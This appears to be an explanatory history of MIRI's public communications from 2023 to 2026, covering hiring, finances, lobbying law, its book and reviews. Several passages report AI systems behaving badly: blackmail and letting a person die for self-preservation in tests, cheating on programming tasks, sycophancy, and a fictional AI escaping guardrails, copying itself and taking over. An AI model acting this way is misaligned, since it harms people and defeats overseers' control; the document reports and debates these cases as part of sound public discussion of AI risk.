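MIRI hired two senior managers at about the same time, Thiergart for research and Duleba for communications. Duleba had led large engineering teams on Google Maps and Analytics before becoming a relationship counsellor. MIRI listed no background in politics or journalism in its announcement, but her first job was to build a team, and she had plenty of experience managing teams.

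### Three requirements for a writer

Duleba began full-time in September 2023 and hired three people between February and April 2024. Harlan Stewart joined as a generalist in February, and Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe joined as writers in late April. Stewart had taught mathematics and programming and worked as a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Howe had taught high school English for nineteen years, and had given money and time to MIRI's predecessor organisation before that.

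In the communications strategy, Duleba wrote that staffing was MIRI's main constraint. She wanted people who wrote or spoke extremely well, could stick to valid arguments, and shared MIRI's view of the danger. Many candidates had one or two of these qualities, but few had all three.

Duleba did not expect to keep the rule forever. She thought it was easier to explain the danger of AI to someone who already wrote and reasoned well than to teach great writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI. By the same invented figures, dropping the agreement requirement would raise the share of suitable applicants to one in a hundred. But new writers need training, and in early 2024 only two people could have provided it, so she insisted on all three requirements for the first few hires.

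That was a reasonable way to protect an organisation whose main asset was its reputation for honesty, since a single careless article could do it lasting damage. But the search took months, and a team of people who already agree may find it hard to notice where an unconvinced reader stops following. Howe's years in the classroom were some protection against this.

Duleba hoped to add more writers, spokespeople, a second generalist and a social media specialist. Stewart wrote in the newsletter that the team expected to "scale up significantly" over the coming year. But towards the end of 2024 Duleba stepped back as the team's manager to concentrate on working with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties. She had led the team for little more than a year and had published its strategy about half a year earlier.

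### Disagreement about the audience

The new writers found that their colleagues agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but disagreed about how to explain them. Howe, who wrote MIRI's recap of the year, was surprised by how much people's ideas of the audience and their theories of change varied.

The senior staff had spent years arguing with technical people. They knew the many ways a clever reader can go wrong while following MIRI's argument and wanted to prevent each mistake. Some of the newcomers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, who may struggle with any technical argument. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

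Suppose the team has to explain why people could not simply unplug a dangerous AI. A researcher might want to give three reasons: the AI could behave well until it was safe from interference, it could copy itself to other computers, and its owners might be unwilling to shut down something so profitable. Leaving out any of these would give a sharp reader an objection. A teacher might choose one reason and illustrate it well, because most readers will not reach the third. Both writers are being honest, and neither can show from experience alone that the other is wrong about readers they have never met.

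By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. The team talked some of it through at a retreat in August and adjusted its priorities later in the year after conversations with advisers and policy insiders in Washington. The team tried to settle other questions by experiment. Rogero tried out services for rapid message testing, in which researchers typically show different wordings to different people and compare their answers. Duleba collected her colleagues' beliefs about how people respond to the argument and checked them in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

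A message test can reach hundreds of people in a day, but it mostly measures their first reaction. In a long conversation, a manager can learn exactly where someone stops agreeing, but has time for only a limited number of these, and people willing to talk about extinction for an hour are probably unusual. National security advisers, whom MIRI particularly wanted to reach, are hard to recruit for either method.

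Howe reported that the work had confirmed some of the team's beliefs and produced new hypotheses, which still needed testing. So a year after MIRI turned to public communication, its staff had not settled how best to explain its case.

### Writing in "hard mode"

Howe described the other cause of delay, the team's standards, in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, which he wrote about six months after he left teaching. He and his colleagues tried to follow these rules:

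- sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, even at the expense of respectability;
- say only what they believe, express uncertainty, and label guesses as guesses;
- never knowingly use a weak argument, however well it might work;
- ask for what they think is needed, without inflating the request in order to bargain it down;
- hide no intentions, and avoid plans that depend on a long series of other people's reactions;
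- write to prompt useful action and not to win applause;
- keep party politics out, including any phrase that might bring it to mind.

Howe's rules exclude many of a campaigner's usual techniques. A writer might draft a short, alarming sentence such as "AI companies admit they cannot control what they are building." An editor applying the rules would have to ask which companies had admitted this, whether they were talking about present or future systems, and what "control" meant. The corrected sentence would be more accurate but longer, and fewer people would remember it.

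Howe found that lively writing also had a problem, because most readers are not used to writers who follow such rules and may not notice when one does. If a piece is charming, they may assume that the author is selling something and discount its claims, but they may not finish a piece that is dense and precise. He wrote that the whole team was struggling to apply its standards to pieces for readers who would not work through precise terminology, and that this was his best explanation for how little the team had published.

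He also wrote that MIRI was "barely in the persuasion business at all", because it was only laying out the facts as it understood them. This is hard to reconcile with testing messages unless the team uses the tests to find out which accurate explanation people understand best. But a test may show that one accurate explanation frightens people more than another without informing them any better. A team that always picked the more frightening one would be moving towards the methods it had rejected, even if every sentence it published was true.

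Whether the care was worth the delay depends partly on how much time MIRI thought it had. In 2023 its researchers had given a median estimate of nine years until general AI, and a treaty would itself take years to negotiate, so a year's delay would matter more than if they had expected general AI in fifty years. Howe came to think the team had been too cautious. He wrote in the recap that it planned to err in the opposite direction in 2025, publishing on time even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

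### What the team produced in 2024

The team's most visible regular product was the newsletter, which Stewart revived in April. He and Duleba also ran a press office that answered journalists' questions and arranged conversations with documentary makers. In 2023 reporters had asked for more interviews than MIRI could give. Demand fell somewhat in 2024, but MIRI still thought it needed spokespeople and found the role especially hard to fill.

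The three appearances that Duleba's team listed as highlights were all Yudkowsky's. He took part in a discussion on the website iai.tv in June, appeared on the American television programme PBS News Hour in August, and talked with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November. Duleba had wanted the public to see people other than Yudkowsky, and the list suggests that her team had made little progress with this.

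Some of the useful work was hard for outsiders to see. Staff attended conferences where people discussed AI policy, including the hackers' convention DEF CON. Stewart compiled a digest of AI news about twice a week for his colleagues and later shared it with allied groups. The writers helped MIRI's new technical governance team finish papers in the same year that MIRI wound down its in-house theoretical research. The team's 2024 publications included a study of how countries could verify an international agreement on AI.

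The team missed its target dates for a new website, which launched quietly in early 2025. Howe blamed difficulties with web developers, changes of strategy partway through, and most of all the site's text. MIRI was also working on a book but said very little about it.

Roko asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI had done over the previous twelve months, and a MIRI team member replied that changing direction was a large part of why 2024 had looked quiet. When MIRI posted its year-end update there, a reader found it odd that the review gave barely any details of the year's work. The reply was that much of the energy had gone into "revving up", which meant hiring, setting up teams, moving to a larger office, and working on long projects that MIRI would announce later.

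In May, Duleba had told a reader how she would judge the team's success. She wanted the new staff to be able to write for MIRI without getting important things wrong, the team to publish much faster and turn down fewer interviews, and allies to report that MIRI's materials had helped in policy conversations. Failure would mean that MIRI still depended on a few key people and had produced nothing. By the end of the year, at least one new writer was publishing under his own name. But the team had not sped up much, its best-known interviews still depended on one man, and its allies had little new material to give senators.

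That is a poor result for a year of publicity, though fairly normal for a team in its first year. Books and websites take time, and Howe wrote that MIRI had known from the start it would spend 2024 building capacity. The unresolved argument over audiences was more worrying, because hiring more people would not necessarily end it.

### Two years of money

MIRI could afford a slow start because it received large gifts in 2021. The figures below come from the tax filings that the news organisation ProPublica collects in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

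| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |

Donations covered about 9% of spending in 2024, and MIRI paid for most of the rest from savings and investment returns. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, so the low share does not show that donors disliked the new strategy. Duleba had said in May that MIRI would run one later in 2024, but MIRI dropped the plan when it found it still had just over two years of reserves.

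In December 2024, MIRI expected to have spent $5.6 million that year. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists a total about $900,000 higher, though the two figures may not count exactly the same costs. MIRI forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. At $7 million a year, and without new gifts or investment gains, its net assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted until early 2027.

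About three-quarters of MIRI's spending in 2024 went on pay, benefits and payroll taxes for the 28 people it employed at some point in the year, across all its work. It could keep a small staff of writers and researchers for two years without raising more money, which gave it unusual freedom to say unpopular things. But it could not afford to reach a large audience through advertising. A single thirty-second advertisement during the 2024 Super Bowl cost about $7 million, more than MIRI spent in the whole year. It needed journalists, broadcasters and readers to spread its message for free.

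MIRI did not know who would pay for the work after that. The people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 had not been giving to a public campaign, and some might feel that MIRI had abandoned the work they supported. But far more people had now heard of extinction risk, and "we are not ready to build this, so we should not build it" is much easier to explain to a donor than a theory of rational agents. MIRI wrote that if the money proved hard to find, it would have to "drastically change our plans". It asked for donations partly to find out how hard fundraising would be, though a member of the communications team told one doubtful reader that it was reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

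### What charity law allowed

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains that such charities may not take part in election campaigns. Duleba could therefore ask readers to vote with AI in mind, but MIRI could not tell them whom to vote for.

The law does allow some lobbying. MIRI had opted for a test that sets a limit in dollars, which the tax authority describes in IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. For a charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its mission, the limit is $225,000 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. MIRI's spending of about $6.5 million in 2024 gave it a limit of roughly $475,000:

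$225,000 + 0.05 × ($6,508,698 − $1,500,000) = $475,435

Only a quarter of that, about $119,000, could be spent on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a particular law. A charity that exceeds its limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, and if it lobbies too much over four years, it can lose its tax exemption.

Duleba had cited these rules in October 2023 when a reader asked why MIRI did not set up a policy division. But in 2024, the year it announced that policy was a top priority, MIRI reported spending only $56,933 on direct lobbying, about 12% of what the law allowed, and nothing on grassroots lobbying. Its direct lobbying spending was down about three-quarters from 2023, when it spent $232,701 out of a limit of $427,858.

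These sums leave out much of what MIRI would call policy work. For tax purposes, direct lobbying broadly means giving legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation, and a treaty counts as legislation only once American officials have begun to negotiate it. An employee who explained extinction risk to a senator, told an official that the world needed a halt, or wrote a book calling for one would not necessarily have been lobbying. The law therefore restricted plain speech about extinction very little, and would have mattered more to a group that wanted to argue regularly over the clauses of a bill.

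MIRI could have gained more room to lobby by setting up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, as the reader who asked about a policy division suggested. Such organisations may lobby without limit, although donors usually cannot deduct their gifts to them (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Duleba preferred to advise groups that already lobbied, and thought MIRI was using its resources fairly well. The filings support her in one respect, because a sister organisation would have raised a limit that MIRI was nowhere near reaching. In 2024 MIRI could legally have spent eight times as much on lobbying as it did, which suggests that the law was not what kept its lobbying small.

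## 2025: the website, the book and how they were received

MIRI published most of its planned rock content in 2025. A new website appeared in February, followed by a book and an online reference in September. Until then, people who heard Yudkowsky in an interview and looked MIRI up had found mostly essays for specialists. The new material was written for these people, and MIRI could begin to learn whether they would believe it.

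### "The Problem"

The main text on the new website was "The Problem", an essay that takes about 39 minutes to read. MIRI later added a link to a shorter version, "The Briefing". Rob Bensinger wrote most of the essay, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. Bensinger had argued with technical readers for years and Howe had taught in a high school, so they came from the two groups that had disagreed about MIRI's audience.

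MIRI's older papers on rational agents were hard to follow without mathematics. Bensinger and Howe used almost none, and their five section headings were plain claims, so a reader who disagrees can tell which one they reject. The claims were that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent this if they act forcefully enough.

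Bensinger and Howe also relied heavily on quotations. To show that nobody understands how modern AI works, they quoted researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had said so. They also quoted OpenAI's admission in July 2023 that its alignment methods would not work on a superintelligence. OpenAI had just announced a team to find better methods, which it disbanded ten months later. A Senate aide can check a quotation in a few minutes, more easily than a theory of neural networks.

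MIRI wrote that a superintelligence would, at the very least, be like a small nation of brilliant scientists who worked around the clock and thought ten thousand times faster than people. In a week, they could do about 192 years' worth of thinking. Bensinger and Howe conceded that experiments take time however fast the scientist thinks, just as a car that is a hundred times faster does not make shopping a hundred times faster. But they argued that the designers of space probes already manage with few tests, by planning carefully and running cheap simulations. That makes rapid progress plausible, but leaves open how far planning can replace experiments.

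Bensinger and Howe also answered an objection from economics. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, so a superintelligence might have a reason to keep people around. They replied that the law fails when the stronger party can gain more by taking over than by trading. For example, after the car was invented, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

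MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments responded aggressively and soon. The essay's most immediate request was for an off switch, which Bensinger and Howe said governments could also use in smaller emergencies, for instance if AI systems got stuck in loops and slowed down the internet. An official could therefore agree to the request without accepting the 90% estimate. This is close to inside-game advocacy, except that MIRI stated its full view in the same document.

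The essay kept some jargon, such as "inner alignment" and "loss function", and it takes 39 minutes to read, which is more time than most busy officials will give it. The blog post *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (Bayesian Investor, 2025) called it a "mostly good introduction", but MIRI most needed to know what newcomers thought. In August MIRI also posted the essay on LessWrong, partly because the coming book would cost money.

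### A conditional claim with an unconditional title

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The first of its three parts makes the basic case for the danger, the second tells a story about how it might unfold, and the third explains why alignment is so hard and what governments should do.

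In the story, an AI called Sable gets around its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It then starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Many newcomers ask how a computer program could kill anyone, and the story answers that question.

A detailed story also gives critics more to attack. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, not that it would follow these particular steps. But a reader who finds one step silly may reject the general claim too.

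They attached conditions to that claim that the title leaves out. They wrote that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, and added that they did not mean this as hyperbole. The claim does not cover a superintelligence that people might build in fifty years with a far better theory, and MIRI hopes that somebody eventually will build one.

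Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with both authors, thought the omission went beyond the cover. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote that he was quite sympathetic to the version with conditions but had "a huge problem" with how the book moved between that version and the unconditional one. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, the world may have had powerful AI for years, and researchers may have much more experience of AI systems that misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that none of this would save us, but Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book to support that belief.

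This is partly a criticism of how MIRI communicates. Far more people will see the title than read the book, and the title alone suggests that nobody can ever build a superintelligence safely. Someone who believes that has no reason to support alignment research, or a halt that is meant to end. Howe's rules for the communications team required writers to express their uncertainty, and a six-word title leaves little room for that. However, the title is memorable, and the full claim is too long for a cover. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the claim in his *Book Review*, conditions included, provided it said that everyone "probably" dies.

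The book asks governments for something close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in TIME in 2023. He and Soares wrote that "all over the Earth" it must become illegal for AI companies to carry on as they have been. Kraus describes the proposal as a treaty under which inspectors would monitor most of the world's powerful AI chips and any research that could lead to superintelligence would end. MIRI published a tentative draft of such a treaty on the book's website when the book came out, so officials who agreed with Yudkowsky now had clauses to work from as well as his earlier list of demands. MIRI's governance researchers developed this draft into their draft agreement of November.

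### The online reference and the interviews

In the online reference that Duleba had planned, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly answered objections. One objection is that AI might improve slowly enough for people to adjust. They compared this to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however quickly they grow.

The reference also contains much of their evidence from real AI systems. It lists six examples of AI systems behaving in ways their makers had not intended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, several models in an invented scenario chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, and an earlier Claude regularly cheated on programming tasks. The other three are a Grok model that praised Hitler, a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and chatbots that drove users into delusion or suicide.

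Dividing the material this way kept the book short, but most readers probably never visit the website, so they get the parables without the cases, which are the part of the argument that a sceptical adviser could check. Shlegeris also thought the online material was somewhat weaker than the book, and suspected that MIRI's writers explain simple ideas well but do less well when an argument depends on details.

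Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to bring people to the website and the book. One or both of them appeared on The Ezra Klein Show, Sam Harris's Making Sense, the political programme Breaking Points and the Carnegie Endowment podcast The World Unpacked, and spoke with the science broadcaster Hank Green. MIRI (2025) reported millions of views in total. Soares was now a public face of MIRI alongside Yudkowsky, which partly met Duleba's wish for another spokesperson, although MIRI was still looking for more.

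The interviews, the book and its website completed the cycle Duleba had drawn. But MIRI reported no figures for how many people went from one step to the next, and a million views do little for its policy goal if almost none of the viewers go further.

### How many people it reached

The book reached eighth place on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list and seventh on the combined print and e-book list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on LessWrong. But the book, which came out on 16 September, was not among the ten bestselling hardcover nonfiction titles that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the week ending 20 September.

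The two lists can be reconciled, because five of the ten titles in Publishers Weekly were cookbooks, a diet book and a self-help book, which the Times puts on a separate list. A book could therefore miss the Publishers Weekly list and still rank eighth on the Times list. Neither list gives the number of copies sold, nor does MIRI's year-end post. MIRI did say in the post that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that the purpose was to raise an alarm.

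Newspapers and magazines reviewed the book widely. The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among their best books of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page. Reviewers disagreed sharply, and MIRI acknowledged that some hailed the book as a must-read while others dismissed it. Reporters in the White House briefing room had laughed at the book's claim two and a half years earlier, but few reviewers treated the book as a curiosity. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, said the only question that mattered was whether the claim was correct.

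### Who endorsed it, and what they endorsed

Before the book was published, Malo Bourgon announced its most surprising endorsements in *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book, as did the geneticist George Church and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. Supporters from national security included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Two former officials of the White House National Security Council, Jon Wolfsthal and R.P. Eddy, also praised it. These people were much like the advisers Duleba had most wanted to reach. Later supporters ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, which suggests that the issue was not yet associated with either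 party.

Bourgon had believed that many people found the danger credible but that far fewer would say so in public, especially on the cover of a book with this title. He now thought this "might be much less true" than he had supposed.

Some readers of his post doubted that blurbs reveal much, since a publisher can approach many famous people and print only the replies it likes. Someone who worked on the campaign answered that they had mostly approached people whose support would be useful, without knowing whether they would agree, and would have bet against Bernanke, Church, Schneier, Shanahan and Spaulding agreeing. Another commenter had seen other AI safety projects try for years to get similar endorsements and fail. He thought Bernanke's support was almost no evidence that the book was right, but real evidence that the Overton window had moved.

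Bernanke seems to have heard of the book through a commenter's childhood friend, whose father is a prominent economist. The same commenter guessed that the book would have received roughly the same blurbs in 2021, or perhaps even in 2016. If so, MIRI's views were already more acceptable in public than it thought, and it stayed quiet during years when officials might have listened.

Endorsing the book is also much less than endorsing a halt. Schneier had written in 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, as surprised commenters pointed out. Church went further than most, writing in his blurb that people "can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all", but one can hold that view and prefer means other than a halt. Someone from the campaign said that some readers with opinions of their own had found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and did not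 want to say so in public.

Shlegeris is the clearest case, because he explained himself at length. He thought the first two parts were the best introduction to the danger for ordinary readers, and said he would happily recommend the book to them. But he rejected its thesis, advised skipping the third part, and preferred gradual measures to a halt. If he had written a blurb, a senator reading it would not have learned of these disagreements. So MIRI can fairly cite its endorsements as evidence that serious people will discuss extinction in public, which was in doubt in 2022, but not as a count of people who support a treaty.

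### Critics of the argument

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about AI, their plain speech has spread an error, but the fault lies in their research rather than in how they communicated it. Criticism is relevant to the communications strategy mainly when it concerns how certain they sound or what they ask for.

Kraus's review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, focused mostly on the argument and its certainty. He had worked at the Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that MIRI had advised, so he was not a hostile reader. He found the prose persuasive but the confidence "premature".

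Some of Kraus's objections were to the book's comparisons. It likened alignment to building space probes, whose defects often show only after launch, to nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than people can respond, and to computer security, in which an enemy looks for the one flaw the engineers missed. It also listed ways a superintelligence would be harder to control than a nuclear weapon, such as its ability to copy and improve itself. Kraus replied that AI compares favorably in another way, because nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while today's AI consists largely of fairly harmless chat assistants.

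He also found it implausible that everyone in the Sable story is so careless. Sable can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. It starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus expected lost jobs, scams and other visible harms to alarm people long before that, and governments to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in the online reference that alarm might grow, but wrote that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

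That reply fits awkwardly with MIRI's own plan, which depends on alarmed people making their governments act. If people respond badly to shocks, the campaign has little chance, and if they respond well, the story of Sable is too gloomy. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that alarm is useful only when people already know what to do, so MIRI wanted to explain the danger and draft a treaty in advance. That is reasonable, but it makes the response of governments an open question, which leaves less reason to be certain that everyone dies.

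Kraus mentioned the treaty, without attacking it, as one possible result of greater public alarm. He thought less drastic measures could also be valuable, particularly if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

The most thorough attack on the argument was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published in November. The three build AI for a living and wrote on behalf of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in avoiding a halt, though that does not make them wrong. Matthew Barnett had also complained in 2024, in a comment on MIRI's communications strategy, that MIRI's theory made too few predictions.

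They objected first to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a neural network directly. They thought this was much more like how a brain learns, and that brains learn in fairly predictable ways. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely come to condemn it too.

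Second, Barnett and colleagues objected to the six cases in the online reference, which Yudkowsky and Soares had offered as signs of alien drives. They pointed out that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human behaviour, and that AI systems rarely show the worst of them. Millions of people, they argued, use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. They compared suspecting it anyway to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies means to poison the office.

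The point about human behaviour is fair, but less reassuring than they suggest. Blackmailing a colleague to keep a job is human behaviour, but someone who would do it should not have power over everyone else. They were also writing before 2026, the year of what MIRI later called "a series of rogue AI incidents", though an AI that breaks its rules is still very far from one that plans human extinction.

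Barnett and colleagues' best argument was against the clean break that Yudkowsky and Soares expect between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to do it. They answered that there is a great deal in between. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but much too weak to conquer the world. AI systems will probably spend time in the same position, while people find and correct the systems' faults. GPT-5 follows instructions far better than GPT-1 did because OpenAI fixed one problem after another.

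Neither side can yet show how sudden the change will be. One commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another critical review, sensibly concluded that MIRI's case might still be plausible without a sudden jump in ability, but could not see how it could be certain.

Barnett and colleagues' one complaint directly about communication was that the premises were hard to find among the parables. In the chapter with the main argument for misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 about an invented company, and effectively no experimental research. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier similarly found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that did not quite make sense. MIRI's writers had worried for a year about losing ordinary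 readers by being too technical. Yudkowsky and Soares made the book less technical and lost some of the careful readers whom Duleba had counted on to find MIRI's mistakes.

### Critics of the certainty and the remedy

David Shariatmadari (2025) discussed the authors' tone in his Guardian article, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. The authors cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl as dangers that people wrongly played down. Shariatmadari answered with false alarms, such as Malthus's prediction of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, and recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Yet he did not dismiss the book, reasoning that an overconfident "serial doom-monger" can still be right and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve this message.

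Other sympathetic reviewers criticized the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a needed wake-up call that was a chore to read, though Shlegeris enjoyed the prose. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer who has followed MIRI for years, discussed the dispute over tone in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He pointed out that MIRI and its more moderate rivals each say what they honestly believe, and each also happen to think their own message is better public relations. Both sides should probably be a little suspicious of that coincidence.

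The criticism with the most direct bearing on MIRI's strategy came from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. In a short review on Twitter, which Bensinger answered in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he made three objections to a worldwide ban:

- it was extremely unlikely to happen;
- it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, and more of them would then be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment;
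- it drew attention away from technical and political work that people could do now.

In a comment on Bensinger's reply, he put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and said he wanted to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many measures that each help a little. He feared that readers of the book would neglect these measures, accept a dangerous concentration of power, or give up, since a ban lasting decades would never happen.

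MacAskill also described trying to interest a potential donor in funding AI safety. This person took the risk of a takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double all charitable spending on the field. The conversation went nowhere because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and was annoyed by what they considered a foolish idea. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was largely to blame. Duleba's advisers had warned that MIRI's request could lose other people support in this way, and the sum involved may have been many times MIRI's budget. But this is one conversation, and the cause is a guess. MacAskill was undecided whether the authors' campaign did more good than harm.

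One commenter replied by asking him how the small measures were supposed to add up to survival. If they do not, the commenter wrote, then one of those measures ought to be proposing to the public a plan that would work. Duleba made the same objection to compromise, and it is a good one for people who share MIRI's view of the odds. But for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, a measure that halves it is a large success.

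Bensinger had thought MacAskill was largely content with how things were going. MacAskill denied this, telling him that the present situation was crazy, that an option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and that he did not oppose governments monitoring computing power. So MacAskill favoured something very like MIRI's off switch, though he publicly disagreed with its book.

In a conversation with Bensinger, which Bensinger published, Shlegeris said he thought that the weaker claims, on which he, MacAskill and MIRI largely agreed, mattered most for decisions, but that the book centred on a much stronger one. He would gladly have supported a book that said nobody knows whether humanity will survive, that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction, and that they are not on course to do so. Bensinger replied that critics who agree with MIRI on so much should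 say so more often, especially when writing for a large audience.

Both have a point. Yudkowsky and Soares could not have given a softer estimate without hiding what they believe, which MIRI's rules forbid. But honesty did not require them to build the book around that estimate. They could have said in one chapter that they expect everyone to die, and argued in the rest that even a reader who puts the chance at 10% should want a halt. Such a book might have won over more of the people who already worry about AI. It is harder to say whether it would also have become a bestseller, since a commenter under Bourgon's post had argued that the endorsements drew attention because the title was so stark.

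### MIRI's own account of the year

MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, but saw promising signs. Its staff found that friends and strangers knew more about the danger and took it more seriously, and that journalists covering the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. Staff also found conversations with policymakers more productive than a year before, and some members of Congress said the book had influenced them. MIRI did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

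Most of this evidence came from people talking to MIRI, and they may well have been polite. MIRI seems to have recognised this weakness, because one of the first people it wanted to hire for 2026 was someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. MIRI would have done better to hire that person before the book came out, with surveys ready for the weeks before and after.

The communications team had grown from two people at the start of 2024 to about seven, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2026 it planned to write less and spend more time responding to the news and helping other people use what it had already written. MIRI had noticed that people were more receptive when they heard about the danger from sources they already trusted, which is also a reason not to rely on its own statements. It wanted to hire people to follow developments in AI and keep in touch with journalists and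 allies. The governance researchers would turn their general plans into specific steps that a legislator could propose immediately.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million left. Its central forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million.

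MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 people gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year, and a fund that had promised to match their gifts gave the other $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, and they gave 38% of the money from individuals. So the campaign had attracted new supporters, and many of the old ones had stayed after MIRI turned away from research. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

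Those two gifts made up almost four-fifths of what MIRI raised that winter. With the money from the fundraiser, they roughly tripled its reserves. A year earlier, MIRI had warned that a lack of money might force it to change its plans drastically. When a reader asked under the fundraising post how donors could judge the new projects, a staff member replied that MIRI's past work was a poor guide because it intended to try things it had never tried. The book was the exception, because it had also been new to MIRI.

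## October 2025 to December 2026: calls for a ban reach legislatures

MIRI's book called on governments to outlaw the development of superintelligence worldwide. Within fifteen months of its publication, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. None of the bills became law in 2026, and the Trump administration preferred voluntary measures.

### From an open letter to a Senate livestream

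In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, the new one asked the heads of AI companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

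Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group for which Alfour designed a plan, and was himself arguing for a ban. Still, people with so little else in common rarely sign the same letter. This one was also easy to sign, because it didn't have to explain who would enforce a prohibition or how anyone would recognise a superintelligence before it was finished.

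MIRI (2025) reported in December that it was having a growing number of conversations with policymakers in Washington, and Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress. On 30 April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a livestreamed forum on the existential threat of AI. He asked why countries had not agreed on a treaty, as they had for nuclear weapons, and complained that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the threat. Schumer's guests had given senators their estimates of doom more than two years earlier, but Sanders evidently thought that little had come of it.

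MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes the organisation's work that spring. MIRI published an article in The Hill, a newspaper about Congress, arguing that the United States should lead a global halt. Soares took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Soares also spoke at Harvard, where a survey compared the audience's views on extinction before and after his talk. MIRI had no measurement of this kind when the book came out.

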